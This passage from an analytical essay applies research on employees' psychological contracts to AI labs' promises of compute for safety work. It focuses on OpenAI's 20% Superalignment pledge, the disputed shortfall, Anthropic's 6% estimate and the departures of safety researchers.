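Employees also learn how much safety matters from what their managers say and do every day. Burns and Conchie measured this with nine statements, including that the manager often talks about safety and makes sure staff have the equipment to work safely. They report risk-taking only for the road builders. The builders' risk-taking was more closely related to their manager's daily conduct (a correlation of −0.53) than to how well the company had met its obligations under the psychological contract (−0.29). Few builders admitted to taking any risks, though, which makes both figures less certain.

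Because the score is an average, it cannot show whether inconsistency itself does harm. A manager who gets 5 for talking about safety and 1 for supplying equipment has the same average as one who gets 3 for each, though only the first says one thing and does another. To find out whether staff resent that more than a consistently mediocre treatment of safety, a researcher would have to score words and actions separately, just as a study of breach has to measure promises and delivery separately.

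Burns and Conchie advise companies to involve line managers in writing safety policies, so that the managers can meet the expectations the policies create. For Ruth's lab, this would mean asking the group that allocates chips before the research director promises 1,000 of them.

### Protecting oneself and protecting others

The main difference between these workers and an AI lab's safety team is who gets hurt when the employer breaks its promise. A road builder without proper equipment may be injured himself. Ruth's chips are meant to protect the public, so losing 700 of them puts her in no more danger than anyone else.

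This affects how far the findings apply. Builders and pilots have a selfish reason to stay careful after a breach, whereas Ruth's care over her experiments depends on her conscience and professional pride. A missing harness is also an obvious danger, while people can argue for years about whether a cancelled experiment would have made a model safer. A lab could therefore fall short of its promises for longer before its staff agreed that it had done any harm.

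Regulation is another difference. Burns and Conchie note that employees may attribute an employer's safety measures to the law, which makes it hard for managers to earn trust through those measures. If no law requires a lab to give its safety team a particular number of chips, staff have more reason to see a promise of chips, or a failure to keep it, as a sign of what the lab's leaders care about.

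In *The importance of psychological contracts for safe work during pandemics*, Petery, Parker and Zoszak propose studying psychological contracts in connection with employers' role in protecting the community as well as their own workers, which is closer to Ruth's situation. Of the groups described here, the pilots probably resemble AI safety staff most, since they are highly trained, love their work and feel responsible for other people's lives. But military pilots, unlike lab researchers, usually cannot resign at short notice.

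### Employees who expect their employer to serve a cause

Thompson and Bunderson's idea of ideological currency, described earlier, implies that staff can feel cheated when their employer neglects its cause. One might expect this only in charities, schools and hospitals, where researchers have done most of their work on the subject. Krause and Moore (2017), in *Ideological Currency in the Psychological Contracts of Corporate Manufacturing Employees*, found such expectations in corporate manufacturing too. They took five forms:

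- belief in the cause the company claims to serve;
- practices, policies and a culture that advance its ideals;
- professional pride;
- the well-being of users;
- efforts to benefit a third party.

A pledge of compute for safety most closely fits the second and fifth. The study makes it more plausible that staff at a profit-seeking lab have ideological contracts, though it doesn't show how staff react when the lab breaks one.

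For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers across 157 zoos. Many saw the job as the work that their gifts and circumstances had destined them to do, which is close to what the Protestant reformers meant by a calling. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and were more likely to see it as a moral duty and to make sacrifices for it.

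They also held their zoo to a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Staffers Might Love Their Jobs... And Never Tell You* gives the example of an administrator who spends scarce money on a carousel instead of the animals' living conditions. In most companies, an executive who makes an unpopular decision seems to have poor judgement, but this administrator may seem immoral. A research director who gives the safety team's chips to a product launch could face the same accusation.

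Zookeepers and AI safety staff both work on behalf of others who cannot easily complain for themselves, but their pay is very different. Thompson and Bunderson (2018), in *Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter*, report that zookeepers with lower incomes had a stronger sense of calling. A low-paid keeper sacrifices income for the animals and may expect the zoo to make sacrifices too. A well-paid researcher may feel less entitled to demand sacrifices from her lab, unless she gave up something else to join it.

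USA Today Network's *Turmoil at the Austin Zoo* describes a rebellion by keepers who decided that the zoo was failing its animals. Pay started at $10 an hour with no benefits, and people took the job for the animals. The keepers objected to cases such as the treatment of Babs, an old black bear who could no longer sit up and lay in a kennel for six weeks. In 13 months, 24 employees left the small zoo, including at least five it fired. The case shows that people with a calling will sometimes speak up and leave, but it is unclear how many left because of the animals, since hard work for $10 an hour would drive some people out anyway.

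Bunderson and Thompson's survey tested how a sense of calling affects what zookeepers expect of their zoo, but not how they react to a breach. The few researchers who have studied ideological breach directly have found that it may lead people to work harder. This fits Deng and colleagues' account of hospital staff who try to make up for their employer's failure.

### How an ordinary decision comes to look like hypocrisy

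Staff can also feel betrayed by a leader who believes he has kept his word. Sandra Cha and Amy Edmondson followed a small advertising firm over time, which they call a "young, idealistic organization" (*How promoting shared values can backfire*, Cha and Edmondson, 2003). Its chief executive promoted strong values, and the staff shared them. He then decided to expand the company, and his employees concluded that he was greedy (*When Company Values Backfire*, Edmondson and Cha, 2002).

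Businesses ordinarily grow, and the chief executive had not promised to stay small. But the employees had gradually read more into his values than he had meant. When he did something that conflicted with their version, they took it as a sign of hypocrisy and lost their enthusiasm, without considering that he might have understood the values differently. Cha and Edmondson later developed the case into a theory of how this can happen even when leaders and staff both mean well.

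Something similar could happen at Ruth's lab. Suppose the chief executive often says that safety comes first, meaning that the lab will not release a model that fails its safety tests. Ruth's colleagues take him to mean that safety research gets priority whenever groups compete for resources. When he lends some chips to a product team for a month, he thinks he has kept his word, but they think he never meant it. In Morrison and Robinson's terms, the staff mistake incongruence for reneging. People who care strongly about a value are more likely to make this mistake, because they are more inclined to work out for themselves what the value requires.

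A numerical promise leaves less room for interpretation. If the lab promises 1,000 chips and delivers 300, it has clearly broken the promise, and a charge of hypocrisy may well be fair. But staff could still take the figure as a sign that the lab will favor safety in other disputes too, and feel betrayed by an ordinary product decision even after all 1,000 chips arrive.

Edmondson and Cha advise leaders to invite discussion and ask for honest feedback. That should help when staff have misunderstood a leader, because he can only correct an interpretation he has heard about. It would help little if he really had given away the chips promised for safety work.

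In its idealism and growth, the firm resembles an AI lab more closely than a hospital or an air force does. But a study of one small firm can show only that the process happens, not how common it is. Advertising staff also presumably have less at stake in their employer's values than people who think their work may prevent a disaster.

Goswami and Ha-Brookshire (2017), in *(Un)Breach of Psychological Contract*, apply similar reasoning to promises about the environment. They argue that a company breaches its employees' psychological contract when it contradicts its promises on sustainability, and that this can lead employees to see it as hypocritical. Their paper sets out an agenda for research and does not measure the effect. The closest measurements come from the research on behavioural integrity described earlier, but little of it concerns promises about a cause.

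### Whether devotion keeps people or drives them away

Devotion to a cause could make people stay after a breach, because they care about the work more than about how their employer treats them. It could also make the breach unforgivable. An equation shows that both can be true:

plans to leave = a + b × breach + c × devotion + d × (breach × devotion)

A negative c means that, when there is no breach, devoted staff are less inclined to leave than others. A positive d means that each further point of breach increases their plans to leave by more than it does for others. Suppose breach runs from 0 to 4, devotion is 1 for devoted staff and 0 for everyone else, and a = 2, b = 0.25, c = −1 and d = 0.5. With no breach, devoted staff score 1 on plans to leave and the others score 2. At a breach of 2, both groups score 2.5. At a breach of 4, devoted staff score 4 and the others score 3. A manager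 who had seen only small breaches would wrongly expect devoted staff to tolerate large ones too.

There is reasonable evidence that c is negative. Thompson and Bunderson's review cites several studies in which people with a stronger sense of calling thought less about quitting. But researchers have used 14 definitions of a calling and 23 questionnaires, so they may not all have studied the same thing.

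Much less is known about d. Of the 72 empirical studies in the review, 43 examined what a calling leads to, and only nine examined whether a calling explains or alters another relationship. Brockner and colleagues' finding that the most committed people react worst to unfairness suggests that d is positive, as does the zookeepers' readiness to judge their zoo harshly. The review also describes animal shelter workers who had difficulties with their sense of calling. They responded to the resulting distress in three ways, two of which ended with them leaving the shelter. The finding that hospital staff tried harder after a breach is evidence against a positive d, although someone can work harder for patients while looking for a job at another hospital.

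Staying can also harm employees. The review cites research in which people who felt a calling but could not follow it had more regrets and were less satisfied with their lives. Among Korean firefighters, burnout was more closely linked to post-traumatic stress in those with a stronger calling. A safety researcher who stays out of devotion, but lacks the compute to do her work, may wear herself out.

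Whether devoted staff put up with a breach probably depends a lot on whether they can serve the cause somewhere else. A calling attaches people to a kind of work more than to an employer, and one study in the review suggests that it makes them less willing to consider other careers. A zookeeper who falls out with the only zoo in town may have to stay there or give up working with animals. An AI safety researcher can often move to another lab, a university or a charity and continue similar work, so devotion gives her less reason to put up with a breach. But few of those places have much compute, so Ruth might reasonably stay for the sake of the cause if she thinks that 300 chips at her lab will do more for safety than anything she could get elsewhere.

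## What AI labs promised their safety teams and what they delivered

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for AI safety research. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem the team would work on. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Several people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI says it is keeping its promise. The dispute is partly about facts only OpenAI can check and partly about what the promise meant.

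### The pledge and its purpose

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. The new team was to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI argued that existing methods would not be enough because they rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and aimed to solve the technical problem of aligning it in four years, though it admitted it might fail.

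OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. To check that the automated researcher was safe, the team would search for bad behaviour automatically, examine the model's internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them.

The announcement was also a job advertisement. OpenAI urged machine learning experts to move into alignment even if they had never worked on it, and gave the 20% figure in the opening paragraph, just before saying that it was hiring. A candidate could reasonably have seen the compute as part of the offer. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, posted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also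 said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one.

OpenAI lists Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, as the announcement's authors. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, so new recruits had good reason to think he spoke for the company. But other executives had a say in who got the chips, so Leike and Sutskever were among those who stood to lose if OpenAI didn't keep the promise they had made on its behalf.

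According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped talking about endowing a prize during meetings in the spring of 2023 and began to argue for a team inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars.

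### What people close to the team reported

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs. A few days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported accounts from six people familiar with the team's work.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and these sources said the Superalignment team's budget never came near 20%. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

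The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the problems began. Five said compute became harder to get after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute. Another source said the team had had these problems from the beginning.

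Both accounts could be true, since a shortage that existed from the start could have worsened after November. But if leaders were already refusing requests in September, the struggle over Altman's job cannot fully explain the shortfall. If the refusals began in December, the team may have lost its compute mainly because its protector had lost his position.

In the New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

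Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, and Mowshowitz both took the same figures from the New Yorker, so the figures have only one origin. Some of the New Yorker's four sources may also have been among the six who spoke to Fortune. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people in a dispute with an employer may exaggerate. However, Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI denies reserving the better hardware for profitable work but does not dispute the figure of 1% to 2%. It seems safe to conclude that the team received far less than 20% of OpenAI's compute, although the exact share is less certain.

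### A "retention tool"

Leike also told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This is unusually direct evidence that a promise of compute can work as an inducement, because Leike led the team and wanted its members to stay. If he is right, without the pledge some researchers would have left OpenAI in 2023, or at least thought harder about leaving.

The remark describes the pledge's effect but does not show that Altman made the pledge for that purpose. Leike also cannot know how many people would have stayed if OpenAI had set up the same team without naming a figure. They might have stayed anyway to work with Sutskever or for the pay.

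A promise that keeps people in their jobs also gives them more to lose if the employer breaks it. Mowshowitz objects most when a company volunteers a promise, people act on it, and the company then tells them it was never realistic. He compares this to his own experience with someone who offered to fund a company, then drastically cut the offer after Mowshowitz had given up other opportunities.

### What 20% could have meant

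One of Kahn's sources said there was never a clear way to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not tell the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose, for example, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounts to 100 units a year. Under the first reading, OpenAI promised 20 units a year. Under the second, it promised 5 units a year for four years, or 20 in total. Under the third, it also promised 20 in total, but could deliver 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

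Many others took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including chips it acquired after July 2023. The words "secured to date" count against this reading, but they are easy to miss.

The table shows what each reading would require if OpenAI's total compute tripled every year. That growth rate is invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI's compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
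| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading is worth 40 times as much as the least generous.

A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share as the company grows. Five units are 5% of the total in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. A researcher who joined in 2023 expecting a fifth of OpenAI's chips to go to safety research could find it getting less than 1% of them in the third year, even if OpenAI kept this version of its promise.

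OpenAI's compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier, so its supply must have grown faster than the world's.

### Which readings the reported figures break

The team existed for about ten months, all in the first year of the pledge. If OpenAI's total stayed at 100 units throughout, a share of 1% to 2% would be 1 to 2 units a year. That is between a twentieth and a tenth of what the team was due if the promise was 20 units a year, and less than half if the promise was only 5. By comparison, Ruth's imaginary team got 30% of what the research director had promised.

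OpenAI could have delivered 5 units a year to the team if its total compute was growing quickly during those ten months. Two per cent of 250 units is 5 units, and so is 1% of 500 units, so its total compute would have had to average between 2.5 and 5 times what it had secured by July 2023. To deliver 20 units a year, it would have needed an average of 10 to 20 times that amount.

All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This clearly breaks a promise of 20 units a year, but not necessarily a promise of 5, because a team that received exactly 5 would also be far short of 20. Only the later figure of 1% to 2% suggests that OpenAI broke the weaker version of the promise too.

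Neither report shows that OpenAI broke a promise to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, which runs until July 2027. In the example, a company that had delivered nothing for three years could still provide all 20 units in the fourth year with 0.7% of that year's compute, or the full 80 units with 3%.

This reading has some merit. OpenAI planned to develop an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards, so it was reasonable to expect the team to need more compute later. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which nobody could have used in 2023.

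But the team asked for more compute during its first year, and leaders refused. Delaying compute because researchers are not ready to use it is different from delaying it when they have experiments waiting. OpenAI also disbanded the team long before the fourth year, so any compute it delivers by July 2027 may help other people work on alignment but will be too late for the experiments the Superalignment team wanted to run in early 2024.

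### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI had promised only 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the senators left out that limit and so asked about a larger commitment than the company had made. They also asked OpenAI to state what percentage safety research was actually getting, but only if it did not intend to keep the commitment.

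OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was upholding its pledge. He described it as a commitment to give AI safety at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI had secured, over a multi-year period. He wrote that OpenAI had always intended those resources for safety work across the company, not just for one team. Because he had answered yes to the first question, he did not have to say what percentage safety research was getting.

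Altman then posted a shorter version, which NDTV (2024) reproduces, saying that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. He too left out the words about compute already secured. Read literally, this is a promise of 20% of a growing total, or 800 units in the example, whereas Kwon's letter could mean as few as 20. NDTV's report on the clarification also gave the larger version, summarising Kwon's letter as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

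The original announcement gives OpenAI some support, because it does not clearly promise all of the compute to the Superalignment team. The company pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, but it also said that it expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI's wording gives much less support to the idea that the pledge covered safety work in general. OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to address misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. It also introduced the 20% in the same sentence as the new team. A reader in July 2023 would naturally have thought that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, that the new team would control most of it, and that other safety work would continue on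 a separate budget.

The difference could be large. Suppose OpenAI was already using 15 units of compute a year to filter harmful requests and test models before release. If that work counts toward a pledge of 20 units, OpenAI would have to add only 5 for superintelligence alignment, rather than the full 20. Under the broader interpretation, a company could meet much of its pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

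OpenAI's priorities within safety were also changing. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about the need for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical work on making future ones safe. There may be good reasons for the change, but compute used to test OpenAI's next product does not obviously count towards what the company promised in 2023.

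OpenAI's reply therefore corrects the common mistake that it promised the whole 20% to a single team, but it also broadens the pledge's original purpose. The figure of 1% to 2% covers only one team, so it isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI has met the broader commitment that Kwon described. Outsiders would need to know how much compute every safety team received, which work OpenAI counts as safety, and how much compute it had secured by July 2023.

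### Reneging, inability or incongruence

The reports contain some evidence for each of the three causes of breach in Morrison and Robinson's model. The lack of an agreed way to calculate the 20% suggests incongruence. An executive who took the pledge to mean 5% a year, for safety in general and mostly towards the end, could have refused a request for more chips without feeling he was breaking a promise, while a researcher who took it to mean 20% from the start would have seen the refusal as a betrayal.

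But misunderstanding does not explain everything. Murati reportedly replied that the commitment was unrealistic, not that Leike had misread it. Leike had also helped write the announcement. If executives thought he was interpreting it too generously, they could have told him what they took it to mean and given the team a timetable. According to Kahn, the team never got that explanation.

It is harder to argue that OpenAI was unable to keep this pledge than it would be for most promises of compute, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had already secured. Some of the chips may have arrived late, but none of the sources gives this as the reason for the refusals. When Murati called the pledge unrealistic, she may have meant that OpenAI could not give up a fifth of its compute and still train new models and serve its customers. That would be a serious constraint, but it would result from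 the company's decision to put those uses first.

The most likely explanation for the team's shortage is therefore reneging, of the kind Morrison and Robinson attribute to unwillingness. OpenAI had the compute, the team asked for it repeatedly, and leaders who knew about the pledge decided to use it elsewhere. Incongruence helps explain why people still disagree about the size of the shortfall and whether OpenAI has broken its public promise. The judgement that OpenAI reneged depends mostly on former or unhappy employees, and an internal record of how OpenAI meant to deliver the 20% could change it.

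Reneging need not mean that anyone lied in July 2023. Leike and Sutskever presumably hoped to receive the compute they announced. Altman may have meant it too, and changed his mind when he saw what it would cost. If Murati's remark means that executives knew from the start that they would not deliver, they misled the staff. But she may have been giving only her own opinion in hindsight. The source who told Kahn that the shortage began immediately makes it somewhat more plausible that executives never intended to deliver.

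### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic has published an estimate of how much compute it uses for safety research, although it does not seem to have promised any particular share. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released on 17 September 2026, describes three measurements that would help the public follow what AI labs are doing, including how a lab allocates its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

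Anthropic regards this as a conservative estimate. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the estimate leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic also says the share is a poor measure of its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. This is a fair point, since a team that studies a finished model may employ many people and use few chips, but a company with a low share would also have an incentive to make it.

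Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1% to 2%. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's is a share of the whole company's compute, which would include what it uses to answer customers. If a lab used half its compute for research, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers safety research throughout the company, while OpenAI's covers only the Superalignment team, one of several groups there that worked on safety. Anthropic also measured a single week, which may have been unusual.

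Anthropic's 6% could be more compute than the 20% OpenAI promised if it is a share of a larger total. In the invented example, 6% of all compute in the third year would be 54 units, more than twice the 20 units OpenAI would owe if it had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute each year.

Employees can still perceive a breach when no one has promised them a number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. Efforts include people's time as well as chips, so his statement is consistent with the 6% figure. But a researcher who joined because of such statements and expected a third of the compute to go to safety might feel misled by that figure, while one who expected 3% might be pleased.

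In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, hoping those companies will adopt it too. Offering responsible conduct as a reason to join is close to what Thompson and Bunderson meant by ideological currency. It helps Anthropic hire people, but it also gives those recruits more to object to if the practice lapses.

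### Making a promise of compute checkable

The argument over OpenAI's pledge has lasted partly because outsiders cannot check whether the company kept it. Anthropic's number is more informative than a general assurance, but it is the company's own estimate. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

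Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that all the leading AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, for safety research and for customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He wants to make it possible to slow AI development, because a limit on research is hard to enforce if nobody can see how the chips are used. A safety team could also use the reports to check whether it was getting its share.

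In the OpenAI dispute, an audit could establish how many units of compute each team received and whether they came from old chips. But it could determine whether testing a new version of ChatGPT counts towards a pledge on superintelligence only if the company had defined this beforehand. To be checkable, a pledge of compute has to specify the amount, in fixed units or as a share of a stated total, as well as the delivery deadlines, the kind of chip, and the work that counts.

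### Promises of staff

A lab can also promise to hire more staff. In May 2021, Google vice-president Marian Croak said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 in the coming years. Google had recently lost the two leaders of its ethical AI group, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in public disputes, and it needed to persuade other researchers that it still valued AI ethics.

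Staff are easier to count than chips because team members generally know how many colleagues they have. But Google's target of 200 people for its ethics team was set only for "in the coming years", so nobody could say when Google had missed it. It is unclear whether the team ever reached 200. A company could also meet such a target by reclassifying existing employees, which would technically keep the promise without adding any work on ethics.

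Hiring more staff may not give each researcher more resources. If 100 people share 1,000 chips and the company hires another 100 people without buying more chips, each person's share falls from ten chips to five. The company would have kept its promise to add staff, but a researcher who hoped to run bigger experiments would be worse off.

### Reorganisations and broken promises

OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew. A company can close a team without breaking its promises to the staff, who may continue the same work in another department with the same compute and more influence over products. But their new managers may also expect different work from them.

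Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a smaller case from 2026. OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When it disbanded the team, it transferred all seven members to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Despite the similar name, the team had a different task from Superalignment, which did technical research on how to control future systems.

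Platformer does not report that OpenAI had promised the Mission Alignment team a share of compute or a certain number of staff, so there is no known shortfall. Members could still feel that OpenAI had broken an implicit promise if they had taken the team's creation as a sign of lasting commitment. Whether they saw it that way would depend on what OpenAI told them when they joined and what work it gave them afterwards, which cannot be determined from the transfers alone.

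The end of the Superalignment team was both a reorganisation and part of a dispute about resources. Before OpenAI moved its members elsewhere, the team had spent months asking for compute that it did not get, so there was a shortfall however one views the closure. If OpenAI had given the team its full share of compute until May 2024 and then let the researchers take their projects and chips to other groups, it would have had a good case that it was still keeping its pledge after the reorganisation.

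## Departures from AI labs compared with what the research predicts

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligence. The next year, it lost nearly half of its staff working on long-term AI risk within a few months. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) takes this count from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April. He said about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. About 16 of them remained by August, he said.

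The Superalignment team got far less compute than its members expected, so a broken promise is an obvious explanation. But safety researchers also leave labs that promised them nothing. The research on psychological contracts suggests five more specific predictions, and the departures could have contradicted any of them:

- People closest to the promise leave first, because they notice the shortfall and it affects their work. This is wrong if staff with no claim to the compute left just as early and as often.
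- Leavers talk more about lost trust than about scarce resources, since perceived breach correlates more strongly with mistrust than with any other outcome. This is wrong if most of them complain mainly about chips.
- Leavers move to employers that offer what the lab withheld. This is wrong if they mostly go to places with less compute.
- Labs that never promised a share of compute lose fewer safety staff than labs that did, when both deliver the same amount. This is wrong if the losses are equal, as one would expect from Montes and Zweig's finding that promises matter little.
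- Some of those who stay speak up, and others put in less effort. This is wrong if they carry on exactly as before.

### Who left and what they said

The table covers the main departures from OpenAI in 2024 and three from 2026 that help to test the theory. "The team" means Superalignment.

| Date | Person and role | Link to the 20% pledge | Reason given | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | William Saunders, OpenAI researcher | Member of the team | None at the time | Not announced |
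| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | Outside the team | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | Later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief scientist | Co-led the team and co-wrote the pledge | No complaint | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI head of alignment | Co-led the team and co-wrote the pledge | Company priorities, safety culture, compute | Anthropic |
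| Aug 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI cofounder | Led alignment work after the team closed | Wanted to focus on alignment and technical work | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| By Aug 2024 | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff at OpenAI, including some of the above | Mixed | Mostly unstated | Various |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI senior adviser on AGI readiness | Outside the team | Limits on what he could publish, among others | Independent policy work |
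| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell, OpenAI AGI Readiness team | Outside the team | Her team closed and she saw no suitable role | Later Eleos AI, a research non-profit |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic head of safeguards research | Different lab | Found it hard to let values govern actions | Not announced |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Different lab | The race to superintelligence | Not announced |
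| Oct 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI transparency lead | None known | Too little care between launches | Not announced |

Only Leike complained publicly about compute when he left. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes lacked compute. But he gave more prominence to a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities". Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarised his complaint as too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Leike's posts did not mention the 20% pledge, so even he did not publicly give a broken promise as his reason for leaving.

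### Whether those closest to the pledge left first

The order of departures roughly fits the prediction. Saunders, Sutskever and Leike had all left by mid-May 2024, while Brundage and Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, stayed until the autumn. Kokotajlo is an exception because he was outside the team but left a month before its leaders.

Departure rates are a better guide than a few well-known names. The team's December 2023 paper had 12 authors, and seven had left by late August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. If all 12 were among Kokotajlo's 30, then 7 of the other 18 had also left, which gives rates of 58% for the authors and 39% for the rest. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, and excluding them lowers the authors' rate to 50%. With so few people, a difference of this size could easily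 be due to chance.

Staff further from the pledge may also have found it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quotes a former employee on the company's safety procedures: "I could never really tell what we had promised". Someone who can't tell what was promised is less likely to perceive a breach, which would help explain why the team's members left at a higher rate, if they did.

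The pledge may also have delayed departures. If Leike is right that it was an effective "retention tool", some of the researchers who left in 2024 would have left in 2023 without it, and the breach only ended the delay. Safety-minded staff were also leaving OpenAI long before the pledge. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders quit in 2021 to start their company.

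The evidence supports this prediction only weakly, because Sutskever and Leike, who were closest to the pledge, were also among those most involved in the company's other disputes.

### Lost trust and scarce compute

Most of the leavers who gave reasons cited the behaviour of OpenAI's leaders. Kokotajlo came closest to describing a broken psychological contract, though his complaint was about a promise, or something like one, that was unrelated to chips. He told Goldman that OpenAI's conduct was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he described it, AI companies would evaluate long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use the results as a template for regulation. Kokotajlo was disappointed but not surprised when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most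 powerful models, in August 2024.

According to Obsolete, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said in April 2025 that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. He had already left, so this change cannot have been his reason for leaving.

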